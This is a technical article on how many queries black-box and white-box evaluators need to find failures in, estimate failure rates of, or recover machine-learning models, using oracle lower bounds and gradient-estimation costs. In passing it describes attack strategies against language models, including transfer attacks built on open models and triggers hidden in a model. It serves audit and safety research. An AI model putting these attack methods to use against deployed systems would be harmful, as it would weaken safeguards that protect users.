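# Query complexity of black-box and white-box evaluation of learned models

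## Kinds of access and how queries are counted

Query complexity, a measure from theoretical computer science and optimisation, is the number of questions an algorithm must ask about an unknown function to solve a problem about it. It ignores everything else the algorithm does. People who evaluate machine-learning models face much the same problem. A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs that is far too complicated to understand by reading its definition, so evaluators learn about it largely by trying inputs. The number of inputs they need to try depends on what they get back each time.

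Suppose two evaluators examine the same language model before its release. One can only send prompts and read replies through the developer's interface. The other has a copy of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. The second evaluator can do everything the first can, and can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the model's numerical input would raise or lower the probability of a harmful reply. Many researchers hold that this makes the search for failures more efficient. Once "access" and "query" are defined precisely, researchers can use complexity theory to work out how much more efficient the search becomes, and on which problems.

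### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two categories of its own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the evaluator has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs, sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, search without gradients, attacks developed on another model and tried on this one |
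| Grey-box | Also sees some internal quantities, such as output probabilities or activations (the values of units inside the network) | Attacks guided by output probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model indirectly, but cannot copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on internal activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning (further training) |
| White-box | Has the weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune | All of the above, and copying the weights |
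| Outside-the-box | Has code, documentation, training data, or results of the developer's own tests | Checks on data and methods; no queries to the model |

Grey-box access covers a wide range, and Casper and colleagues count de facto white-box access as the form of it closest to white-box. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four kinds, since an auditor may have either the model or its training data without the other.

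Their position is in their title. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit. It then asks in which contexts an auditor needs more. The two positions are compatible, and query complexity gives one way to answer that question, by counting the queries a given task requires when certain facts about the model are known in advance.

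### The oracle model

The theory represents the evaluator as an algorithm and the model as an oracle. The oracle is the algorithm's only source of information about an unknown function $f$, and it answers one fixed kind of question about $f$ at points the algorithm chooses.

Query complexity is meaningful only for a class of functions. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) illustrates this with the task of finding the lowest point of $f$. If that point is $x_\star$, the one-line program "output $x_\star$" solves the task without any queries, but it fails on every function whose lowest point lies elsewhere. The theory therefore fixes a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and requires the algorithm to succeed on every member. The algorithm may use anything that is true of the whole class, but it can learn which member it faces only by querying the oracle.

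The definition also needs an accuracy $\varepsilon$, the largest error allowed in the algorithm's answer, and a failure probability $\delta$. A deterministic algorithm, whose next query depends only on the answers so far, has $\delta = 0$. A randomised algorithm also makes random choices, independent of the function, and may fail with probability up to $\delta$. The query complexity of the class is the smallest $N$ for which some algorithm, on every $f \in \mathcal{F}$, makes at most $N$ queries and gives an answer within $\varepsilon$ of correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is a worst-case measure because the algorithm is fixed before the hardest function for it is chosen.

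A class of functions can be so broad that no finite number of queries is enough for every function in it. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives the example of minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function with no limit on how far the minimum lies from the starting point. However many queries are allowed, the class includes a function whose minimum is too far away to reach.

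This model, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed for optimisation in the 1970s, does not count computation between queries. Braun, Guzmán and Pokutta (2014) write in *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* that information replaces computation as the limiting resource. Lower bounds are therefore very strong, because they hold however much computing power is available and usually need no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Upper bounds are weaker for the same reason, since an algorithm that makes few queries might take impractically long to choose them. Chewi reports that this worry has proved unfounded in optimisation, where the best algorithms in the oracle model are practical. The same may not be true of searching a language model's prompts, which is a different problem.

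Because query complexity does not count computation, an auditor with white-box access could use the weights to compute $f$ on every input without making a query. Taken literally, the query complexity of any question about $f$ is then zero. The theory can therefore measure only the advantage of an auditor who uses the weights just to obtain gradients at chosen inputs.

Three kinds of oracle matter here. A value oracle returns $f(x)$ at the queried point $x$. A gradient oracle returns $\nabla f(x)$, the list of rates at which $f$ changes with each input coordinate, and usually returns $f(x)$ as well. (Training instead uses gradients with respect to the weights.) A local oracle returns everything about $f$ in some small neighbourhood of $x$, but not the size of that neighbourhood.

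A local oracle reveals far more about a function than any real interface does, so lower bounds proved for it are stronger. From its answer the algorithm can compute the value, the gradient and all higher derivatives at $x$, so a task that needs $N$ queries to a local oracle needs at least $N$ queries to a value or gradient oracle. *Acceleration with a Ball Optimization Oracle* (2020) applies this reasoning to a version in which the neighbourhood has a known radius. Braun and colleagues call an oracle local if it gives the same answer at $x$ for any two functions that agree in a neighbourhood of $x$. Without this condition, an oracle could encode the location of the minimum in the slope it returns at a kink, where a convex function has many valid slopes.

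All of this assumes that the developer answers truthfully. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) points out that the auditor cannot detect a developer who uses some other model to answer every query, and suggests giving the model to a trusted third party who answers instead.

### Three tasks, and facts that outputs cannot settle

Let $f(x)$ be a score for how bad the model's output is on input $x$, and call $x$ a failure if $f(x)$ exceeds some threshold. An evaluator may want to find one failure. They may instead want to estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution (say, next month's user traffic) is a failure. Or they may want to recover the model, which means returning a function that agrees with it on every input.

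Recovery is the most demanding of these. Someone who has recovered the model can look for failures and compute the failure rate without further queries, since only queries are counted. Yadav and colleagues prove more generally that any learner that identifies a model exactly in $T$ queries can also audit it in $T$ queries. The converse fails, and they give a counterexample in which the auditor wants to know whether one particular feature ever affects the label given by a linear classifier, which labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Each answer comes with a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that gets the opposite label. The difference between the two inputs is parallel to the weight vector, so one query shows whether the feature has a non-zero weight, but not how long the weight vector is.

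A model's failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs, and the evaluator may not have the right one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes passive evaluators, such as benchmarks, which draw test inputs from a fixed evaluation distribution, from adaptive evaluators, which choose each input based on earlier answers, as an algorithm in the oracle model may do. The preprint also gives its white-box evaluator samples of the model's deployment inputs, which the other two don't get. Comparing the white-box evaluator with the others therefore mixes the benefit of access to the model's internals with the benefit of access to deployment inputs.

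Some properties of a model cannot be determined from its outputs, no matter how many queries are made. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. Formally, if a score $s$ measures the property, then $h_1(x) = h_2(x)$ for all $x$ implies $s(h_1) = s(h_2)$. Whether a model has a failure is testable, and so is its failure rate under a known distribution. Whether the developer has deleted a certain person's record from the training data is not testable, because training with the record and training without it could produce the same function. Yadav and colleagues leave data deletion and privacy out of their framework because they consider these properties of the learning algorithm, not of the model.

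If the two runs end in identical weights, white-box access cannot tell them apart either, and only outside-the-box evidence about the training can help. Other facts that queries cannot test are visible in the weights. In a network of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), doubling all the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, so an evaluator who sees only outputs cannot tell which version the developer has.

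The definition of testability also doesn't specify how many queries are needed, because it quantifies over all inputs at once. Casper and colleagues observe that finitely many queries to a black-box system give no guarantee without additional assumptions. In the oracle model, the choice of class provides those assumptions.

### Proof by adversary

An algorithm that solves a task with $N$ queries is enough to show that the task needs at most $N$, but showing that it needs at least $N$ requires ruling out every algorithm that uses fewer. The standard method is to imagine that the oracle is replaced by an adversary who has not yet decided which function the algorithm is querying.

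A resisting oracle is an adversary that answers each of the algorithm's queries in a way that leaves as many functions in the class possible as it can. If two functions still fit every answer when the algorithm stops, and they require different outputs, then the algorithm's output is wrong for at least one of them. The adversary can then choose that function as the true one. This is valid because a deterministic algorithm makes the same queries whenever it gets the same answers, so it would have made the same mistake if that function had been fixed from the start.

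For example, let
$$f(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$
be a linear function, where $w$ is an unknown vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let the task be to recover $w$. With a value oracle, $d$ queries are enough, because querying $(1,0,\dots,0)$ returns $w_1$, querying $(0,1,0,\dots,0)$ returns $w_2$, and so on. But $d-1$ queries are too few. Suppose the adversary answers 0 every time. Since $d-1$ points cannot span $d$ dimensions, some vector $v$ of length 1 is perpendicular to all the queried points. Both $w = v$ and $w = -v$ then fit all the answers, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart. The query complexity is therefore exactly $d$.

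One query to a gradient oracle is enough to recover the linear function $w \cdot x$, because its gradient is $w$ at every point. This works even if the oracle doesn't return the function's value. For an input with a thousand coordinates, one gradient query replaces a thousand value queries. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* to introduce their work on networks.

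Counting suggests this result but does not prove it. The vector $w$ consists of $d$ numbers, a value is one number, and a gradient is $d$ numbers. Milli and colleagues argue in this way when they say that their own algorithm for networks is close to optimal. Counting gives the right answer for unit vectors, but it can fail for other classes because a single exact number can encode many others. Suppose we change the class by dropping the condition on length and requiring every weight to be a whole number from 0 to 9. The function is still linear, but the value $f(1, 10, 100, \dots)$ now has the weights as its decimal digits, so a single query to a value oracle recovers all of them.

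Classes at the other extreme assume almost nothing about the function. Chewi takes all functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube that change by at most $L$ times the largest change in any one coordinate, and asks for a point whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For $\varepsilon < L/2$, every deterministic algorithm with a value oracle needs at least $\lfloor L/2\varepsilon \rfloor^d$ queries. The adversary again answers 0 everywhere. If the cube is divided into that many cells, any cell without a query can contain a dip deep enough to make the algorithm's answer wrong. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and ten dimensions, the bound is ten billion queries. A gradient oracle does not help, because the gradient in a flat region is zero whether or not there is a dip nearby.

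### Randomised algorithms and Yao's principle

The adversary can keep two functions consistent with its answers only if it can predict the algorithm's queries, because it must tailor the function to them. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) notes that the argument therefore does not apply to randomised algorithms, whose queries depend on random choices.

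The loss can be real. Return to linear functions with $w$ of length 1, let inputs be of any size, and call $x$ a failure if $f(x) > 2$. Against a deterministic algorithm the adversary answers 0 to the first $d-1$ queries, as before, and $v$ and $-v$ both remain possible, with no failure in common. Finding a failure takes $d$ queries. A randomised algorithm can draw one point $x$ from a normal distribution and ask for its value $a$. With probability 1 the value is not zero, and then the point $3x/a$ scores exactly 3. One query has done the work of $d$. (The failure rate, for inputs from the standard normal distribution, needs no queries at all. The score then follows a standard normal distribution whatever $w$ is, so the rate is about 2.3% for every function in the class.)

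Determining whether randomness also reduces the number of queries needed for recovery requires a lower bound that covers randomised algorithms, and the usual tool is a principle that Andrew Yao published in 1977. A randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones, because it becomes deterministic once all its coins are tossed in advance. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over the functions in the class. For any randomised algorithm $R$, and for deterministic algorithms $A$ with the same number of queries,
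$$\min_{A}\ \Pr_{f \sim P}[A \text{ errs on } f] \;\le\; \max_{f}\ \Pr[R \text{ errs on } f].$$
The proof is an averaging argument. If every deterministic algorithm errs with probability at least one half on a function drawn from $P$, then so does $R$, and $R$ must therefore err with probability at least one half on some particular function. A well-chosen distribution thus replaces the adversary in the lower-bound proof. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) stresses that one must fix this distribution before choosing the algorithm.

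For recovery of $w$, let $P$ be the uniform distribution over unit vectors. After any deterministic algorithm has made $d-1$ queries, some hyperplane through the origin contains all the queried points. The mirror image of $w$ in that hyperplane gives the same value at each of these points and is as likely as $w$. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two, so it is right with probability at most one half. By Yao's principle, every randomised algorithm with $d-1$ value queries has some $w$ on which it errs at least half the time. Randomisation therefore does not reduce the number of queries needed for recovery, although it reduces the number needed to find a failure from $d$ to 1.

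In Yao's original theorem, the worst-case expected number of queries for the best randomised algorithm equals the average number for the best deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution of functions. The theorem assumes finitely many functions and finitely many algorithms. Braun and colleagues caution that both may be infinite in optimisation, and that it is not known for which families the equality holds. Lower bounds need only the inequality that the randomised number is at least the deterministic average, which still holds. For the convex problems they study, randomised algorithms need essentially as many queries as deterministic ones in the worst case.

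Carmon and colleagues study the search for a point where a smooth function is nearly flat, with an oracle that returns the function's value and every derivative. For deterministic algorithms, their adversary rotates a hard function step by step to thwart the queries, while for randomised algorithms they rotate it once, at random. The lower bound depends on the accuracy in the same way in both cases, but the randomised case needs more dimensions. A bound of $T$ queries takes $1 + 2T$ dimensions against deterministic algorithms and on the order of $T^2 \log T$ against randomised ones. Srivastava applies the same method to safety evaluation, with a randomly placed trigger set (the inputs on which a model behaves badly while behaving normally everywhere else) in place of the random rotation.

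### From the class to one given model

If a lower bound holds for a class of functions, every algorithm that makes too few queries fails on some function in the class, but that function may not be the model being evaluated. The bound is relevant to that model only if the model belongs to the class and the evaluator knows nothing else about it.

The second condition is easier to overlook. A linear function whose weights are digits belongs to the class of all linear functions, where recovery takes $d$ values, but an evaluator who knows the weights are digits needs only one. An evaluator who remembers the prompt that broke last year's version of a model may also need only one. When both conditions hold, the bound means that fewer queries can't guarantee success in advance, though an evaluator may still succeed with fewer by luck.

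Upper bounds on query complexity apply to a specific model more readily than lower bounds do. An algorithm that succeeds on every function in a class within $N$ queries also succeeds within $N$ queries on any model in that class, whatever else the evaluator knows.

Yadav and colleagues measured how far the typical number of queries can fall below the worst case. They audited decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of simple tests, to learn whether a given feature affects the result. Each answer included the path the input had taken through the tree. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Over 1,000 runs on trees of depth 15, the audit took an average of 10 queries for a tree with 1,158 nodes trained on census income data, 2 for one with 4,196 nodes trained on forest-cover data, and 54 for one with 1,030 nodes trained on credit data.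 The auditors knew that the model was a decision tree. The evaluator of a large language model has no class that narrow that is certain to contain the model, and a class wide enough to be certain leads to bounds like the ten billion queries above.

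## How many outputs one gradient replaces

An evaluator can treat the search for one failure as an optimisation problem. If the inputs are lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, the evaluator starts from an ordinary input and changes it in small steps that raise the score $f(x)$, until the score passes the failure threshold. The gradient of $f$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. An evaluator with white-box access can compute that direction, while one with black-box access has to estimate it from outputs.

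### The efficiency claim

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box audits partly because of this difference. They write that many black-box and grey-box attacks (inputs designed to make the system fail) are "simply indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones".

The argument for white-box access has three premises. The first is that following a gradient finds failures more effectively than unguided search does. Attacks on image models usually follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and white-box methods dominate that field. The second is that many black-box attacks also rely on gradients but get them indirectly. Some compute a gradient on a different model, whose weights are available, and try the resulting input on the target. Others estimate the target's own gradient from its outputs over many queries. The third is that white-box access makes it easy to get a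 more precise gradient.

The claim is about many black-box attacks, and Casper and colleagues grant that some others are competitive, particularly against language models, including local search, evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and prompts written by people. They do not say how many outputs it takes to estimate a gradient, or how much computation a gradient requires compared with an output. Complexity theory has fairly exact answers to both questions.

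### Two ways to estimate a gradient

Assume that $f$ is $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Let $e_i$ be the input with 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. For a small $\theta > 0$, the finite-difference estimate of the partial derivative in coordinate $i$ satisfies
$$\left|\frac{f(x+\theta e_i)-f(x)}{\theta}-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|\le \frac{L\theta}{2}.$$
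Estimating the full gradient takes one value of $f$ at $x$ and one more for each of the $d$ coordinates, or $d+1$ values in total. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so $d = 150{,}528$ and one gradient takes 150,529 values. At 100 queries a second, that is about 25 minutes.

With exact values, the evaluator can make the error as small as they like by shrinking $\theta$. Real outputs are rounded, however, and dividing by a small $\theta$ magnifies the rounding error. If each value is off by up to $\eta$, the total error per coordinate is at most $L\theta/2 + 2\eta/\theta$. The best choice of $\theta$ reduces this bound to $2\sqrt{L\eta}$, which is about 0.0014 when $L=1$ and outputs are rounded to six decimal places. Errors of that size in all 150,528 coordinates could produce an error vector of length 0.55, possibly longer than the gradient itself.

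The other common method changes all the coordinates at once. It draws a random direction $z$ whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, and computes
$$\hat g=\frac{f(x+uz)-f(x)}{u}\,z$$
for a small $u$. This two-point estimate needs only two values of $f$ for any $d$. *Derivative-free optimization methods*, a 2019 survey, calls the search that uses it Nesterov random search, after a 2017 article by Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny, though the idea is much older.

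Let $g$ be the true gradient. As $u$ shrinks, the fraction approaches the slope of $f$ along $z$, which is $g\cdot z$, so $\hat g$ approaches $(g\cdot z)\,z$. The average of this over random $z$ is exactly $g$, but a single estimate is usually far from it. If the first axis points along $g$, then
$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2=\|g\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[z_1^2\,(z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_d^2)\right]=(d+2)\,\|g\|^2,$$
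because $z_1^4$ averages 3 and each of the other $d-1$ products averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a variance of $(d+1)\|g\|^2$. For the image, the root-mean-square error is therefore $\sqrt{150{,}529}\approx 388$ times the length of the gradient.

Averaging $m$ independent estimates divides the variance by $m$. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the gradient's length would take about 15 million random directions, whereas finite differences recover the gradient almost exactly from 150,529 exact values. The two-point estimate is therefore a poor way to learn the gradient, but it is useful in a search that can make progress without learning it.

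### What the estimates cost a search

Finding a global maximum is infeasible for most functions, so the theory covers the weaker goal of finding an $\varepsilon$-stationary input, where the gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest possible increase in the score from its value at the starting point. If the score is a probability, $\Delta$ is at most 1.

With a gradient oracle, the evaluator repeatedly moves from $x$ to $x+g/L$, where $g$ is the gradient at $x$. Smoothness guarantees that each step raises the score by at least $\|g\|^2/2L$, which is more than $\varepsilon^2/2L$ while the gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$. The total gain cannot exceed $\Delta$, so the search ends within $2L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ gradient queries, as Carmon and colleagues state for the equivalent problem of minimisation. The dimension does not appear in this bound. The method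 needs only the gradient at each point.

With two-point estimates, the same calculation gives a bound that depends on the dimension $d$. On average, a step $h\hat g$ changes the score by at least
$$h\|g\|^2-\frac{Lh^2}{2}(d+2)\|g\|^2.$$
The first term is the same as for the true gradient, but the second, which allows for curvature, is $d+2$ times larger because the estimate's average squared length is $(d+2)\|g\|^2$. The best step size is $h = 1/(L(d+2))$, and the average gain is then at least $\|g\|^2/(2L(d+2))$. This guaranteed gain is $d+2$ times smaller than a gradient step's, and each step uses two values, so about $4(d+2)L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ values bring the average squared length of the gradient over the run down to $\varepsilon^2$. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020), another survey, also gives the order $d/\varepsilon^2$ for smooth functions.

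Suppose $L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 for the image. Gradient ascent then needs at most 200 gradients. Replacing each gradient with finite differences takes about 30 million values, and the bound for two-point steps is about 60 million. Both estimates scale with $d$, because finite differences use more values at each step and two-point methods take more steps. An attack on a real classifier may need far fewer queries, since it can stop at the first misclassified image.

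The same factor of $d$ appears for convex functions, where the aim is to get close to the true minimum. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied algorithms that evaluate random functions, whose average is the function of interest, at two points each. After $k$ rounds, the error of their method is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, compared with $\sqrt{1/k}$ for methods that see the gradient, so reaching the same accuracy takes $d$ times as many rounds. They also proved that no method based on such pairs can do better, except by constant or logarithmic factors.

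### Lower bounds for exact values

That lower bound relies on randomness in the oracle's answers. For exact values, the known algorithms had the factor $d$, but for a long time nobody had shown that randomised methods needed it. A cleverer algorithm might use about $d$ queries once to learn which directions matter, then reuse those directions. It would need closer to $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ queries than $d/\varepsilon^2$. Counting the numbers returned does not rule this out, because one exact value can encode many numbers, as the linear function with digits for weights showed.

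Xia and Yuan (2026) ruled it out in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*. They consider $L$-smooth functions whose gradients have length at most $L_0$, and set $B=\min\{L\Delta, L_0^2\}$. For any algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon$-stationary point with probability at least 2/3, the number of exact values needed in the worst case is at least of order
$$\frac{dB}{\varepsilon^2}.$$
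This holds even for randomised algorithms that may query any point. It requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be small compared with $B$, and $d$ to be at least of order $(B/\varepsilon^2)\log(2+B/\varepsilon^2)$. When $L\Delta\le L_0^2$, the bound matches the two-point method's $dL\Delta/\varepsilon^2$ up to a constant.

The hard functions consist of about $B/\varepsilon^2$ stages, each with its own hidden direction. The algorithm learns almost nothing about later directions until it has found the earlier ones, and finding each one takes about $d$ values. What it learns in one stage is useless in the next, so it needs about $dB/\varepsilon^2$ values in total.

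*Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Peng, Tang and Jia, 2026) gives an explicit constant for deterministic algorithms. With $T=L\Delta/\varepsilon^2$, every deterministic algorithm needs at least $dT/500$ queries on some function, provided that $T$ lies between 1 and $d/\log(ed)$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. For the image, that range extends to about 11,600. At $T=100$, the lower bound is about 30,000 function values, while finite differences use 30 million. How the number of queries grows with dimension and accuracy is therefore known, but the two explicit counts differ by a factor of about a thousand. The guaranteed advantage of gradients in this example is a factor of 150, since 200 gradients replace at least 30,000 values.

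The bound of Peng and colleagues also covers an oracle that returns parts of the gradient. Each query returns the value and the slope in as many directions as the algorithm chooses, and counts as one unit plus one more per direction. A full gradient then counts as $d+1$ units, the same as estimating it by finite differences. The lower bound still holds when queries are counted this way, so gradients lose their advantage, up to a constant factor, if each number in them is counted separately.

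*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closed a similar gap for convex functions. For functions on the unit ball with a fixed limit on their slope, finding a point within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum takes on the order of $d\cdot\min\{d,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ exact values, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier lower bounds for randomised algorithms, proved by Braun and colleagues, gave only $\min\{d,1/\varepsilon^2\}$. Those bounds hold for every local oracle, including ones that return gradients, so they could not show that having only values requires more queries. A classifier's loss is not convex in the pixels, but the convex result shows that the factor $d$ does not depend on non-convexity.

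ReLU networks have kinks, so they are not smooth in the sense these theorems require. Xia and Yuan also treat functions with kinks, using a weaker goal called Goldstein stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients within distance $\delta$ of the point to have length at most $\varepsilon$. The number of exact values needed still grows at least in proportion to $d$, under similar conditions on dimension and accuracy.

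### Noisy outputs

Many systems give different answers to the same input. Suppose each value of the linear function $w\cdot x$ has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and inputs have length at most 1. (Without that limit, the evaluator could scale up the inputs until the noise no longer mattered.) Without noise, $d$ queries recover $w$. With noise, the evaluator can repeat each of those queries $k$ times and average the results, which leaves a total squared error of $d\sigma^2/k$. Reducing this to $\tau^2$ takes $k=d\sigma^2/\tau^2$ repetitions of each query, or $d^2\sigma^2/\tau^2$ values in all. For the image, with $\tau=\sigma$, that is about 23 billion. A gradient oracle with the same noise in every coordinate needs $d\sigma^2/\tau^2$ queries, again fewer by a factor of $d$.

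Curvature further increases the number of queries needed. To estimate a single partial derivative within $\tau$, the evaluator must keep the step $\theta$ at about $\tau/L$ or less, because the function curves too much over a longer step. Dividing by such a small step amplifies the noise in the difference. Averaging the noise down enough takes about $8\sigma^2L^2/\tau^4$ pairs of values, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many queries.

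The number of outputs needed to replace one gradient depends heavily on whether the evaluator can repeat the noise. Duchi and colleagues study pairs of values that come from the same random draw, as when a simulation runs twice with the same random seed. The noise then largely cancels in the difference, so the evaluator can make the step as small as it likes. When each draw allows only one value, the known methods were much weaker for some time. Duchi and colleagues report a general method whose error after $k$ queries is of order $d^{16}/\sqrt k$. They credit Kevin Jamieson and colleagues with simpler methods for some of these problems, which only compare two points. They credit Ohad Shamir with optimal methods for quadratic functions and with lower bounds for the single-value case.

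### The computing cost of a gradient

Computing the whole gradient takes only a constant factor more computation than computing the function once, however many inputs there are. Until the 1980s, one gradient seemed to take as much computation as $d$ outputs, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box*. If it did, query counts would be misleading, because white-box access would save queries without saving any computation.

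The method is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation when applied to neural networks. A program that computes $f$ is a sequence of simple operations, and the method works backwards through them, finding how much the final result depends on each intermediate number. Take $f=x_1x_2x_3$, which a program computes as $v=x_1x_2$ and then $f=vx_3$. The last operation gives $\partial f/\partial v=x_3$ and $\partial f/\partial x_3=v$, both of which the program already has. The first operation then gives $\partial f/\partial x_1=x_3x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2=x_3x_1$, with one multiplication each. The backward pass handles each link between operations once, so the number of operations it needs is proportional to the number in the program.

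Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version of this in 1983 with a constant of 3. Their result applies to functions built from arithmetic operations and counts only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. K. V. Kim, Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky proved it for all elementary operations, with a constant that depends on which operations the program may use. Even if the constant were 10, the gradient for the image would take the work of 10 evaluations instead of 150,529, or about 15,000 times less.

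Computing all $d^2$ second derivatives by standard methods takes about $d$ times as long as one evaluation. Gradients therefore give an evaluator the most additional information available for little additional work.

Backpropagation needs a lot of memory because it must store the intermediate results of the forward computation or recompute them. Peng and colleagues note that, for this reason, methods that use only output values are popular for fine-tuning large language models. These methods use about as much memory as running the model, so a single graphics processor can tune models that are too large for it to tune with backpropagation. An auditor who has the weights but limited hardware may therefore estimate gradients from outputs. Backpropagation also requires access to every operation in the program. If part of the system is a physical measurement or a call to someone else's software,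 backpropagation cannot compute gradients through that part.

### When few directions matter

The factor $d$ is a worst case, and some functions are much easier. It came from assuming, in the calculation for two-point steps, that the function may curve as strongly as $L$ allows in every direction. Peng and colleagues instead assume that the curvature working against the search, summed over all directions, is at most $LE$, which replaces $d+2$ in the calculation with $E+2$. $E$ therefore acts as an effective dimension. If the function curves in only 50 directions, $E$ is at most 50, and the algorithm doesn't need to know which directions those are.

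Under this condition, randomised methods provably need on the order of $ET$ values, as long as $ET\le d$, and this is the best possible up to a constant factor. Deterministic methods cannot get the full saving. With $E=50$ and $T=100$, a two-point method that accepts only steps that improve the score needs at most about 63,000 values for the image, down from 60 million but still about 300 times the number of gradients.

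How small $E$ is for real attacks is an empirical question. Peng and colleagues cite earlier analyses of fine-tuning that attribute the success of value-only methods to low total curvature. Those analyses concern changes to a language model's weights, so they are not evidence that only a few pixel directions matter to an image classifier.

An evaluator can also search in few dimensions, for example by varying only the brightness and rotation of an image. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, show that in two dimensions an algorithm using only values finds an $\varepsilon$-stationary point in order $1/\varepsilon$ queries, and that no deterministic algorithm using both values and gradients improves on this order. With two quantities to vary, black-box access therefore increases the number of queries by at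 most a constant factor. If both quantities are confined to a fixed range and the search may end at its edge, the order falls to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, again using only values.

Additional smoothness helps only to a limited extent. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, assume that the second derivatives also change at a limited rate. Their value-only method then needs on the order of $d^2+d^{3/2}\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ queries, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, this is fewer than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ of ordinary gradient ascent only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^3$, which is about $3\times10^{-16}$ for the image. With gradients instead of values, the same method has a bound of $d+d^{1/2}\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, which is smaller by a factor of $d$.

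### Stationary points that are not failures

A search can also stop where the score is flat but still below the failure threshold. Carmon and colleagues stress that a nearly stationary point of an arbitrary smooth function may be far from optimal. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum is much harder than finding such a point. For functions whose first $p$ derivatives change at limited rates, this takes at least on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d/p}$ queries in the worst case, even if each query returns every derivative. No gradient attack is guaranteed to find a failure in a model that the evaluator knows only to be smooth.

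This weakens the conclusion an auditor can draw from an unsuccessful gradient attack, but it does not help black-box attacks that estimate gradients. With accurate estimates, these attacks stop at the same flat places after about $d$ times as many queries. The bounds do apply directly to failures if the gradient has length at least $\gamma$ at every input that is not a failure. Gradient ascent then cannot stop early, and it reaches a failure within $2L\Delta/\gamma^2$ steps, each of which requires $d+1$ function values if the evaluator has to use finite differences. Evaluators can rarely check this condition in advance.

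Attacks that do not follow a gradient are harder to compare, because the upper bounds for gradient estimates don't show how quickly these attacks find a failure. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps a population of inputs and modifies the best of them, and it can jump out of a flat region where gradient ascent would stop. Casper and colleagues observe that gradient-based and black-box methods also find different failures in language models, since gradient-based methods tend to produce unintelligible prompts and many black-box methods produce natural language. They recommend using both, and describe hybrid attacks that start one method from the result of the other. An evaluator might use random search to find a promising region and gradients to climb from there.

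### Gradients from another model

An evaluator with black-box access to the target may have the weights of a similar model. They can run a gradient attack on this surrogate and test the result on the target with one query. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, were developed on open models in this way. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because a surrogate provides more information about the target than the target's class does.

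The surrogate can be useful even if it is not very similar to the target. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The evaluator can measure the target's slope along the surrogate's gradient using two of the target's values, then take a step of the best length in that direction. The guaranteed gain is
$$\frac{c^2\|g\|^2}{2L},$$
which is $c^2$ times the gain from the target's own gradient. For a random direction, $c^2$ averages $1/d$, so in the image example any surrogate with a cosine above about 0.0026 beats a random direction on average. If the cosine is at least 0.1 throughout the search, 40,000 values are enough, compared with 60 million values for random directions or 200 true gradients.

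Transfer thus removes most of the disadvantage of black-box access when a good surrogate exists. It also supports the premise that gradients make attacks effective, since the attacker still computes gradients on the surrogate. However, the cosine is likely to be lowest where the target differs most from publicly available models, for example because its developer trained it on unusual data. An attack built on a surrogate has little chance of finding failures that only the target has. If the surrogate attack fails, an attack using the target's own gradient might still succeed.

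## Recovering a model from outputs or from gradients

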